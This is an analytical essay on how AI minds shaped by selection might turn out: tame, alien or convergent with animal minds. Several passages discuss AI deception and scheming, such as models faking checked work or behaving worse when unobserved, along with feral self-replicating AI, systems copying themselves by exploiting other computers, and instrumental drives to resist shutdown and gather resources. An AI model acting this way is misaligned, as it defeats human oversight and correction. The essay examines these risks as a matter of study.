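That holds for traits on which the breeders disagree, but having many breeders makes no difference when they all reward the same trait. If a trait makes every breeder 2 per cent more likely to copy a model, the ratio of models with the trait to models without it doubles in about 35 generations, whatever else the breeders want. Friendliness could spread this way, as could an ability to seem more competent than the model is.

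The three also pointed out that selection continues after a model leaves the company. A firm may breed for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that keep people scrolling or get past filters, and adversaries may favour versions that are good at attacking. Boudry grants this and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He says the harm is real but comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He is right about who is to blame, but for predicting what AI systems will be like, it hardly matters whether a manipulative system evolved blindly or was bred for profit. His reply preserves the claim that people are still in charge but makes it much less reassuring.

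### Chess engines

The main objection in the April paper was that breeding for intelligence, unlike breeding for milk, weakens the breeder's control. Boudry's counterexample was chess programs, which surpassed every grandmaster and stayed as easy to control as before. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come either from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs show that a system can be skilled without being ambitious. But Boudry and Friederich explain why these programs are a poor guide to systems with what AI researchers call situational awareness. A chess program lacks this awareness because it has no knowledge of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world. Boudry and Friederich accept that developers will probably build systems that have it, because such systems will be more powerful, and that these systems could be selfish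 in the ordinary sense of the word.

One of Boudry's readers argued that an engine can play superb chess without wanting to win, but that a machine that was best at making an economy grow might need to want growth, because the task is too open-ended for fixed rules of thumb. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers such worries by distinguishing an animal's goals, which are lasting drives that belong to a self, from a program's goals, which are narrow targets that depend on context. Boudry writes that a model with no instructions will "just sit there impassively".

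This was a fair description of chatbots, but it fits agents less well. One of Boudry's readers objected that agents already pursue goals, and for increasingly long periods. Long tasks require persistence, at least until they are finished. Whether that persistence turns into a drive that outlasts the task is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by studying chess programs.

### Deception, evolved or imitated

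Müller, Steels and Szathmáry wrote that language models already show skill at deception, and that this makes it harder for any breeder to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks the models produce lies when lies fit the story they are continuing, because they learned from text by people who lie. He cites Séb Krier of Google, who observes that a model will write like a rogue AI in a scenario about rogue AI, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

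Deception can evolve in biology without conscious intention, but the deceiver must gain something from it. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know that it is deceiving anyone, yet its genes spread because the mimicry works. Boudry argues that a deployed language model gains nothing similar, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone. If anything, deception lowers a model's fitness, because laboratories retrain models that they catch deceiving people.

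He is probably right about where much of the lying comes from. The claim that nothing depends on the lying is too strong, because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers and customers choose between models. A model that convincingly pretends to have checked its work may please more people than one that admits it hasn't, and retraining removes only the deception that somebody catches.

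In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich considered a cleverer deceiver, an agent that works out what its breeders dislike and hides it. They objected that this story is circular, because only an agent that was already selfish would hide anything. This is a good objection to the story about a schemer, but it doesn't apply to cases like the moth's, which involve no scheming. If a few models happen to behave worse when nobody is checking, and developers discard only the models they catch, those few will survive without any motive to hide. The paper's other requirement is harder to meet. To count as Darwinian, the trait would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever responding effectively, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

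In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues treat the origin of deception as secondary because both evolved and imitated deception could help a system escape. They are right about the danger, but their argument is weaker as a forecast of motives, because imitated deception should depend on the context, while evolved deception should keep appearing wherever it helps the system spread.

### Computer viruses as a precedent

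Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will go feral, by accident or through malice, but he doubts that this would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses and worms have been loose since the 1980s, and he calls them a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-propagating software. Some rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Defenders have always caught up before the damage became catastrophic, and he expects tame AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones.

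Most computer viruses hardly evolve, which is why Boudry and Friederich classed them as a marginal case of natural selection. Experience with these viruses shows that people can cope with self-copying programs that depend on human programmers for new tricks. It is much weaker evidence that people could cope with programs able to invent and inherit new tricks themselves.

Other considerations do favour Boudry. One reader pointed out that every processor belongs to somebody, so a feral system would have to steal an enormous amount of computing power unnoticed to retrain itself, though it would need far less to change only its prompts or code. Another noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a stranger than bite one. *Getting Back to Nature* reports that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild. Newly feral AI systems might therefore start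 out friendly and rather helpless. They would stay friendly only as long as friendliness did not reduce the number of copies they made of themselves.

Boudry also observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison has some force, because feral software would need working data centres and power stations, which for now need people. But a parasite can kill many hosts without wiping out the species.

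### Judging by behaviour

In the July reply, Müller and colleagues also stand by their warning about the rare failures that tests of outward behaviour miss. If they are right, a breeder can keep full control of reproduction and still breed something terrible. They add that usefulness trades off against controllability, which makes the problem worse.

Boudry accepts that people will probably have to judge AI systems from the outside, but denies that this is new, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Such breeding can go wrong, and the joint paper notes that potato breeders have often produced poisonous plants by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene. Still, a bad potato poisons only a few people before the breeder discards the variety. Breeding by results works when breeders can survive their mistakes and learn from them. The dispute is about whether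 people could do the same with AI's rare failures, and the history of potato breeding can't settle it.

The two sides also differ over what to do under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. They cite reports that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and have copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this behaviour. Boudry objects that precaution also harms people, and blames it for keeping them from nuclear power, vitamin-enriched rice and a Covid vaccine. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

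The two sides disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human control. Boudry and Friederich illustrate this with a scenario from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots in a walled jungle fight for control of the factory that builds them. They disagree with Hendrycks about whether market competition already resembles this scenario, and with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about how close we are to it.

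They add that even escape might not bring back blind selection, because highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, much as people now plan the evolution of wheat. But then the AI systems would be the breeders, and the tameness of later generations would depend on those systems' goals. If several systems bred descendants in competition, the argument about markets would apply again, but with no human customers.

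### Tame motives and unspecified minds

On this view, AI systems' motives are fairly predictable as long as people do the selecting. The systems will try to please whoever decides which of them to copy, and will have little will to survive for its own sake. The view leaves open whether they will think like us. Heylighen says that human-like reasoning does not imply a human-like desire for power. A system could also be perfectly obedient yet reason in a way no person could follow, because breeders who judge by behaviour will keep any inner workings that produce the behaviour they want. For example, a farmer can use a sheepdog or a robot to bring in the flock without knowing how either one represents a sheep.

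## The view that evolved AI minds will be alien in ways no one can specify

Supporters of the third view can't say what evolved AI minds will be like, but they are confident that those minds won't be like ours, just as you can be confident that a particular lottery ticket won't win without knowing which one will. They find this ignorance alarming, whereas someone who expects AI to stay tame doesn't need to know how it thinks. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the best-known statement of this view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect advanced AI to pursue something that would look pointless to us, and to wipe us out as a side effect.

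### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote about the space of possible minds in 1984, as Yampolskiy (2014) recounts in *The Universe of Minds*. Yampolskiy treats every mind as software and argues that there are infinitely many. Yudkowsky pictures this space as a giant sphere with all of humanity in "one tiny corner", in a podcast interview that the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) quotes in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He compares the differences people see in one another to slight differences in colour between cars of the same make and model.

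Applied to evolved AI, the argument has three premises. First, selection tests what a system does, and many different internal designs can pass the same test. Second, only a small share of those designs work like a human mind. Third, nothing steers the search towards them. The evolved system will therefore probably work differently from a human mind, though nobody can say how.

Suppose a warehouse tests box-packing software only on whether everything fits and nothing breaks. 200 packing methods pass, and two of them resemble what human packers do. If each of the 200 is equally likely to turn up, a forecast that the software won't pack like a person has a 99 per cent chance of being right, while a guess at the exact method has a 0.5 per cent chance.

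Some positive forecasts are just as safe, though. If all 200 methods put the heavy things at the bottom, anyone who predicts that will be right every time. So the argument gives good reason to think we can't forecast details, but much less reason to think we can't forecast anything. It also doesn't single out humans, since "it won't pack like an octopus" would be at least as safe a prediction.

### Ice cream and bear fat

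Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite evidence that selection leaves much undetermined is what people like to eat. *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) sets out the passage from their book, in which aliens who studied our ancestors could work out that we would crave fat, sugar and salt. The aliens might then predict that our favourite treat would be raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes, and they would miss ice cream. The economist Robin Hanson, reviewing the book in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), adds sucralose and sex with contraception as examples that would have been hard to predict. Sucralose is a more striking example than ice cream because it tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

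The appetite for sugar is also one of Hendrycks's examples. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why people ended up wanting the taste, a proxy for nutrition, rather than nutrition itself. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, and genes that linked sweetness to pleasure were much easier to evolve than genes for a concept of healthy food. Squirrels also hoard nuts without planning for the winter, and in the few studies done, they failed to recover more than 70 per cent of what they hid. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore leaks that experimenters have silenced.

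On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that even if an AI system is helpful today, a small gap between what it pursues and what its training rewarded could grow large when it gains new powers. He compared this to the gap between taste and nutrition, which widened once people invented Oreos and Doritos.

*I ate bear fat* describes a test of the aliens' forecast in which about ten people were served rendered bear fat with honey and salt. Six filled in a survey, and all of them rated it at least 7 out of 10. Two liked it more than ice cream and one liked the two equally. The participants had volunteered to eat bear fat, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. But it suggests that the aliens would have predicted what people enjoy quite well. They would have been wrong about what people mass-produce, which also depends on factors such as cows being easier to domesticate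 than bears.

Predicting that people would like "something fatty, sweet and salty" is a partial success of the kind that matters here, because it gets the general type of food right without identifying ice cream. Sucralose is harder to predict, because doing so requires knowing how the tongue detects sweetness as well as what the body needs. A forecaster who knew both could have said that people would like any harmless substance that activates the same receptors as sugar.

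Yudkowsky and Soares even report a success of this sort for AI. They write that today's models have learned to do whatever makes people press the thumbs-up button rather than what is good for those people, and that theory had predicted this for decades. If so, theorists specified one of the proxies in advance, though it was probably an easy one because training measures button presses directly.

### Empathy and robot arms

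Their argument about kindness goes further, because it concerns a motive many people hope any intelligent being would share. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess at how empathy arose. Our primate ancestors needed to predict one another, which was hard because brains are complicated. But their brains were much alike, so each could predict a neighbour by imagining itself in the same position. This imagining was not kept separate from the ancestor's own feelings, and so we wince when we see somebody drop a rock on their toe.

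An AI system can't take this shortcut. It has no toes and doesn't begin with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people by observing them from the outside. It might predict a person's pain perfectly without wincing itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to robot arms, which do the work of human arms without blood. Someone who had seen only biological arms might think blood was essential, but it is just one way of supplying power.

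They think human kindness also depended heavily on later accidents. They doubt, for example, that slavery would have mostly ended as it did without the Christian belief that all people are equal before God. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think an AI system trained on artificial tasks and text prediction is much less likely to care than an alien society.

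The story about wincing is a guess, as they admit, and the example of robot arms supports both sides. A robot arm has no blood, but it usually has joints, because an arm has to bend. Whether kindness is more like blood or a joint depends on what problem it solves and how many other solutions there are. There are many other solutions if a system only has to seem kind to the people who rate it.

### Kelly's artificial aliens

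The technology writer Kevin Kelly also expects alien minds but welcomes them. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) put the chance that people will manufacture an alien intelligence within 200 years at almost 100 per cent. He thinks people will do it on purpose, because a machine that thinks differently is more useful than one that thinks as we do. A self-driving car, for example, is useful partly because its attention doesn't wander, and problems such as quantum gravity may need kinds of thinking that human brains can't manage. Kelly (2017) later argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that neither people nor machines have general-purpose minds. In October 2025 he was still describing different ways of thinking as the chief benefit of AI, according to *AI as Alien Intelligence* (2025).

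Kelly in effect strengthens the argument's third premise. Yudkowsky and Soares need only claim that nothing pulls AI towards human-like minds, while Kelly describes buyers who push it away from them. But those buyers want unusual abilities. A drug company might pay a great deal for a system that finds patterns no chemist could see, and still want it to take orders. Kelly's aliens could therefore think strangely but want quite ordinary things, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly fear strange wants.

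Kelly's 2015 examples included chess programs and software that picks one face out of billions. He wrote before systems trained on human prose became the most popular kind of AI. He also expected some human traits to be as common among minds as left-right symmetry is among animal bodies.

### Worms, microchips and malformed embryos

The complexity researchers Solé and Seoane took up Kelly's idea in *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022). They asked whether there are alien minds and answered "Yes and no."

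They answered yes because engineers don't have to follow biological routes. They also listed things that human minds did and machines, in their judgement, did not, which were using language with nested structure, mentally travelling into the past and future, reading other minds, telling right from wrong, using tools and surroundings as extensions of thought, and learning from one another. They suspected that machines would acquire these abilities only by evolving, with bodies, among other agents. Language models can now use language with nested structure despite having no bodies, which counts against the idea that there is only one way to acquire such abilities. They aren't a clean example of a second way, however, because they learned from the writing of people, who did evolve with bodies among other agents.

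The objection to this view came from cases where brains and machines have ended up alike. One is the threshold unit, a component that adds up its weighted inputs and responds only when the total passes a certain level. Neurons, artificial neural networks and the networks of genes that control a cell all work roughly like this. Another is vision, where both brains and trained networks begin by detecting edges, apparently because edges are the simplest informative features of natural images.

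The third case is about wiring. If a block of a circuit contains *N* components, the number of connections *C* between that block and the rest of the circuit often follows Rent's rule,

*C* = *kN*<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *k* is the average number of connections per component. Solé and Seoane give *p* as about 0.8 for both microchips and nervous systems, including that of a tiny worm. Doubling the size of a block then multiplies its outside connections by about 1.74, not by 2. Both kinds of system are under pressure to save space and wire.

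Some of these cases are better evidence of convergence than others. The inventors of the artificial neuron modelled it on real neurons, so the likeness is closer to shared descent than to convergence. The wiring rule is better evidence, since chip designers had little reason to copy a worm's wiring. Solé and Seoane also point to birds and mammals, whose brains have evolved separately for about 340 million years and are organised quite differently, yet produce similar behaviour.

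Solé and Seoane end with the biologist Pere Alberch's essay "The Logic of Monsters". Badly malformed embryos don't survive, so selection has never shaped them into working animals. They still fall into a limited number of types, because development can go wrong only in certain ways. Solé and Seoane suggest that alien minds may be similarly limited. If they are right, human minds may still occupy a small part of the space of conceivable minds, but much of the rest of that space is empty.

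All this bears more on how minds are built than on what they want. Minds built the same way could still want different things, just as two chips with identical wiring can run different programs, such as a chess program and a computer virus.

### Weighing designs instead of counting them

The warehouse example depended on each method being equally likely. Counting arguments, as they are known in the field, often rest on the same assumption. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives their general form as follows: there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y we should expect an X. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens them to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that only a minute fraction of possible proteins do anything useful, and conclude that evolution could never have found one. The fraction may be minute, but natural selection doesn't pick proteins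 at random.

A forecaster needs a probability measure, which is a rule that gives each design a weight according to how likely the search is to produce it. Then

probability of a humanlike design = total weight of humanlike designs that pass ÷ total weight of all designs that pass.

Suppose the warehouse trains its software on recordings of human packers. The number of possible methods stays the same, but each of the two human methods becomes 100 times as likely as any of the other 198. The human methods then have a total weight of 200 against 198 for the rest, so the software is about as likely to use a human method as any other kind.

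Some features can't be counted. Say we know only that an agent's memory lasts between 1 and 100 hours. The chance that it lasts less than 10 hours is about 9 per cent if we spread the probability evenly over the hours, but 50 per cent if we spread it evenly over ratios, so that 1 to 10 hours is as likely as 10 to 100. Yudkowsky's sphere has the same problem, because the share of it that humans fill depends on how we draw it.

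Counting possibilities can badly mislead, as neural networks show. Most of the possible settings of a large network that fit its training examples would fail on new examples, yet trained networks usually do well on them. Supporters of the alien view can reply that the new examples tend to resemble the old ones. Nobody can yet test an AI system on powers it doesn't have, just as nobody could test our ancestors on sucralose.

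The size of the space of possible minds therefore settles very little, because the outcome depends on which designs the search favours. Pope thinks Yudkowsky is badly wrong about this. Real data with many dimensions hardly ever fill a sphere. They cluster along thin, twisted strands with vast gaps between them, and Pope expects the same of minds. In one training method he cites, a network with about 30 million adjustable numbers can vary in at most 40 independent ways. Pope acknowledges that ordinary training is less restricted, but he expects the same pattern there.

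Thin strands would make AI systems resemble one another but not necessarily us, since a thin strand can still extend far from human minds. Pope relies on two other claims to argue that AI systems will resemble us. The first is that few learning methods work well, and the best ones resemble the brain's, which uses a great deal of prediction and a little reward. The second is that developers train their models mostly on human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If he is right, the third premise is false, because training on human writing steers the search towards minds like ours.

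In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about text. They argue that a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can imitate friendly people without becoming friendly. This seems right as a warning about motives. It is less convincing about the rest of the mind, since a system that predicts people well must represent a lot of what people represent. Pope's argument also depends on what future systems learn from. Human text would steer a lineage less and less if it learned mainly from artificial tasks and other machines.

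### Whether human evolution is a guide to training

Pope also objects to the ice-cream comparison. He divides any learning system into levels. The top level contains the instructions that set up the learning, which are the genome in people and the training code in AI. Learning accumulates at a lower level, in the connections of a brain or the weights of a network. Evolution works almost entirely on the top level. Each person acquires a taste for ice cream by eating some and enjoying it, rather than having the taste installed by evolution.

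Modern people are fresh copies of the same learning system that ancient people had, trained on different experiences, rather than ancient people in new surroundings. An AI system that leaves the laboratory is a single trained system in a new situation. Pope argues that two systems with different training usually diverge more than one system does between two settings, so human history makes trained AI look less stable than it is. The only lesson he draws from the human taste for ice cream is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions."

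He concedes that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions whose exact shape nobody knows. This is a large concession, because a developer who can't tell exactly what they are rewarding may well reward the equivalent of ice cream.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training differs from natural selection, and think the difference makes things worse. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes and has to produce a whole brain, so evolution favoured compact solutions, and making an animal really care about its friends was a compact way to make it look like a good friend. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly. Llama 3.1 405B, a model they discuss, has 405 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about a thousand times as much space as the genome. A model that large could store an enormous number of friendly phrases without feeling any friendship. They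 add that even if evolution ran again from something like a jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce humans.

In Pope's scheme this compares the wrong levels, because the genome corresponds to the training code, which is also short. He adds that gradient descent already has a strong bias towards simple solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it has some bias but think it can find a far wider range of solutions than evolution can. The two sides disagree about whether real concern for people is a simpler way to pass the tests than a convincing imitation of it, a matter of fact that neither has measured.

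Both sides are mostly discussing how one model learns. In a population of models that people or programs copy and alter, evolution literally occurs, but what is inherited differs from biology. A child doesn't inherit what its parents learned. Pope emphasizes this limit in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that human abilities took off once culture let people pass on what they learned. A copied model inherits everything its ancestor learned, so selection can act directly on acquired habits. Habits learned from human text could then last for many generations if nothing selected against them, and so could bad habits that helped a model get copied.

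*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, proposes that training is more like breeding than natural selection. That would support Boudry and Friederich's expectation that AI systems will be tame, but the earlier objection still applies, because breeders can select only on traits they notice. One contributor to a 2023 discussion, *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, suggested that evolution might again be the better comparison for systems that do a lot of learning about how to learn.

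### How different is alien?

Yudkowsky and Soares also make a weaker claim. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a note on a fictional AI in their book, they say that AI preferences will be weird and "at least slightly different" from what anyone intended. They argue separately that slight differences would be enough for a superintelligence to prefer a world without us. The weaker claim is very hard to deny, since hardly any complicated process produces exactly what people wanted. But a mind that differs slightly from what we intended could still be much more like ours than a dog's is.

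Hanson objects that the reasoning would apply to any change in values, not only to changes in machines. Our descendants will live in conditions in which nobody has tested people, and will presumably want things we would find strange. Most of us don't conclude that they will be alien. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that our descendants will at least start with human brains.

The food examples don't settle how far AI will depart from us, which is a separate question from whether it will. Preferring ice cream to honeyed bear fat departs only slightly from what selection favoured, while contraception can end a family line. Both came from the same evolutionary process, and aliens who knew only that people had evolved could not have predicted that one departure would be small and the other large.

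## The view that natural and artificial minds will share general features

Supporters of the fourth view predict a mind's features from the problems it has to solve. They can accept that nobody would have predicted ice cream and still expect evolved AI to have features such as memory, planning and a way of dividing the world into objects, because a capable mind needs them and there may be few good ways to provide them. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) presents this as speculation about systems that start from very different materials and histories but face similar constraints. Some supporters also expect AI to value survival and resources, but that is a claim about motives and needs a separate argument.

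### Minsky's counting machines

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Minsky (1985) argued that people could converse with aliens if the aliens were willing. His arguments, which he admitted were very weak, start from the fact that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it has to economise.

An animal that stored each scene whole would almost never see the same one twice, because 50 features can be combined in about a quadrillion (2<sup>50</sup>) ways. Its memories would be useless. Grouping features into objects lets an animal recognise a wolf in a valley it has never visited. Minsky thought similar gains in efficiency would lead aliens to divide hard problems into subgoals, look for causes, and plan before filling in details. He also expected them to be self-aware enough to look after themselves.

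Minsky's other argument came from an experiment. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. He and a student, Daniel Bobrow, went through the simplest few thousand. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one.

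Arithmetic also has no close alternatives. If you try to leave out the number 4, you only rename it. If you treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 must equal 0 and 4 plus 5 must equal 3, which is no good for counting objects. Minsky concluded that a mind that tries simple ideas first will find ordinary arithmetic long before it finds any alternative.

Unlike the box-packing example, a search that starts with simple methods doesn't give every method an equal chance, so Minsky's argument would hold even if strange ways of counting vastly outnumbered ours.

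The main weakness of Minsky's argument is that counting was his only worked example. He only suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals were isolated in the same way. What counts as simple also depends on the machine, and lengthening a string happens to be easy in Turing's notation. Minsky thought his arguments might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, while it still cares about survival, communication and control of the physical world.

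### Forced moves

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "forced moves" for solutions that have no workable alternative. A chess player in trouble may have a dozen legal moves, only one of which avoids disaster. The rules don't require that move, but players who want to stay in the game will make it. Because a move is forced only in a particular position, anyone who calls a design a forced move has to explain what rules out the alternatives.

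Energy often constrains animal brains. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its energy. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, argue that energy demands like these favoured certain layouts. One is a central brain. An animal would need 4,950 connections to link 100 sense organs and muscles directly to one another, but only 100 to link them all to a central hub. Another is the loop, which lets insects send signals round the same neurons several times. This takes longer than a one-way chain but needs fewer neurons.

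AI designers face a different trade-off. They largely replaced looping networks with transformers, the networks behind today's language models, partly because a transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once. They had plenty of chips and wanted to save time. Scarce energy may have forced insects to use loops, but engineers weren't under that constraint, although a language model still uses each word it writes as input for the next.

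The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum applies similar reasoning to behaviour on other planets. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien*, he starts from the claim that complex life anywhere must have begun simple and become complex by keeping useful changes and losing harmful ones. This process is natural selection, so aliens should behave in ways that benefited their ancestors, within the limits of physics. For instance, an animal can move through air or water by jumping, floating or using wings, and wings have evolved four times on Earth, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Kershenbaum also found that a slowed-down dolphin whistle sounds rather like a wolf's howl. Both animals call over long distances through surroundings that distort sound, and varying the pitch keeps the message intact.

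He extends this to intelligence, arguing that beings that can build a radio telescope must have had ancestors that gained from being curious and from communicating. He thinks those ancestors probably sang and told stories too. He is less sure about social life, because animals on Earth often cooperate with relatives and nobody knows what aliens have instead of genes.

Kershenbaum infers that if an ability exists, it must once have been useful. This may be false for AI, because an engineer can give a system an ability that none of its predecessors needed. For example, a machine that designs telescopes needn't descend from curious machines. The inference becomes safer the longer a lineage has evolved without much human design.

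### What birds and mammals built separately

Nobody has a theory of intelligence as good as physicists' explanation of why wings work, so biologists compare animals that became intelligent separately. Birds and mammals are a well-studied pair. Their last common ancestor was a lizardlike creature that lived about 320 million years ago. Ravens plan ahead and crows use tools, yet birds lack a neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain that biologists long considered essential for advanced thought. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one.

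Bird brains contain circuits that resemble those in the neocortex. In 1969 the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten argued that birds and mammals inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later argued that the two groups evolved them separately, because the circuits grow from different parts of the embryo. Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 provided new evidence.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared how sensory circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, some neurons receive signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, others combine the signals, and others send the result out. To find when each neuron formed, the team injected chick embryos with a chemical that marks cells while they copy their DNA. In mice, other neurons form before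 the receiving ones, and neurons that combine signals form last. In one of the two chick circuits studied, the receiving neurons form first. Geckos have one circuit that develops like the mouse's and another that develops like this chick circuit.

Judging by which genes are active, most excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, also differ between chicks and mice, while inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, are very similar. Bastienne Zaremba's team found much the same split when they compared chickens, mice and reptiles in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, although excitatory neurons in regions connected with the hippocampus were an exception. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* uses deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control gene activity, and again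 finds that inhibitory neurons are highly similar.

Birds and mammals therefore probably inherited some of the same components and separately assembled them into similar circuits. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also simulated the circuits as randomly wired networks that grew on each species' timetable. The simulated networks developed similar spontaneous activity, which suggests that similar demands shaped the circuits. But the case for separate evolution depends on the assumption that an inherited circuit would have kept developing in the same way. The neuroscientist Maria Tosches thinks the results show that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thinks they fit Karten's ideas better.

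### What octopuses add

Octopuses are a more distant comparison, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. In *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023) examined a part of the brain that octopuses use to form long-term memories. They imaged 892 slices of a tiny piece of it with an electron microscope and traced the connections between cells. In the whole lobe, about 1.8 million incoming fibres fan out to some 22 million small cells, whose signals converge on far fewer output cells.

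Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe*, point out that insects and mammals use a layout for learning similar to the octopus's, in which inputs fan out to many small cells. This allows a small share of the cells to represent each input, which helps keep similar memories apart. But in the octopus, signals run forwards with almost no loops, and each small cell receives a single input, whereas cells in the middle layer of such a network usually combine several.

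The layout may not have evolved independently, either. According to *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain*, these octopus cells resemble cells in the part of a fly's brain that handles learning, and some biologists have suggested that such structures share an origin.

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, conclude that similar pressures have produced "not much" similarity between octopus and vertebrate intelligence. Octopuses mostly live alone and die young. Most of their neurons are in their arms, and an amputated arm goes on exploring in complex ways. An octopus and a crow might both solve a puzzle without thinking alike. If so, the animal evidence better supports predictions about what AI systems will be able to do than about how they will do it.

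### Abilities that recur and abilities that appear once

Some mental abilities have evolved more than once. *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, reports that apes and members of the crow family separately evolved flexible planning, complex social skills and something like memory for particular events. Cuttlefish seem to have such memory too. In one kind of experiment, they learn that the same cue means different things in different settings, and must later recall where they learned each rule to choose correctly. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* concludes that memory for events evolved separately in mammals, birds and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* adds elephants and whales to the list of clever animals, and mentions play, altruism and a grasp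 of abstract numbers among the traits they share with apes.

The list may exaggerate the agreement, because researchers usually test animals for abilities they first noticed in people. Barton and Barrett remark that psychologists ask whether crows are feathered apes but never whether apes are wingless crows. They also doubt that anyone can separate an ability from the body that uses it. For example, a baby who fails a standard test of understanding that hidden objects still exist may pass if experimenters put weights on its arms or stand it up.

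Full language, in which speakers can combine words into an unlimited number of new sentences, has appeared only in humans. We can't tell from a single case whether language is very hard to evolve or whether we were simply the first to evolve it. Minsky reasoned that because we were the first highly intelligent species on Earth, we probably became intelligent in some likely way, but one success is weak evidence about which ways are likely.

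An ability that is rare in animals may be common in machines. Barron and colleagues think that among animals only humans have "reflection", a term from computer science for a system's ability to represent and change its own processing. Ordinary computers that store their programs in memory already have it. Language models also have language, though they learned it from humans.

### Which pressures reach as far as AI

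In 2023, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, proposed using convergent evolution to find pressures that will also act on AI. Their main example was sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. Scientists from another universe who knew nothing about water could work out a fair amount of physics from this repeated shape, even if they had only 3D models of the animals and some of their evolutionary history. We are in a similar position with minds, because we can see which features recur but lack the theory that would explain why.

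These researchers describe the streamlined shape as an attractor. Its basin is the range of starting points from which selection carries a lineage towards it. Sharks and dolphins both started inside the basin because both had backbones, while invertebrates in the same water haven't evolved such bodies. Anyone making a forecast about AI therefore has to establish whether AI is inside the relevant basin. The researchers suggest that deep pressures may explain multicellular bodies, agency, intelligence and, much more speculatively, sentience. They warn that AI may be outside some of the basins, and that even a pressure that does act on AI may be weak compared with others.

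AI research also provides some evidence of convergence. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) lists 14 features of neural networks that different research groups invented at least three times. It includes five inventions of attention, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Four of these came from different fields and had no authors in common. This supports the idea that few designs work well. But engineers read one another's papers and use similar chips, so their inventions are less independent than the evolution of wings in birds and bats. These inventions are also weak evidence about brains, which may solve the same problems differently.

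### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence, the best-known argument that minds will share motives, doesn't depend on evolution. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that unless its designers took special care, even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself and acquire resources, because these would help it win more games. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in a 2012 paper and developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists five things that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, inventing better technology and acquiring resources.

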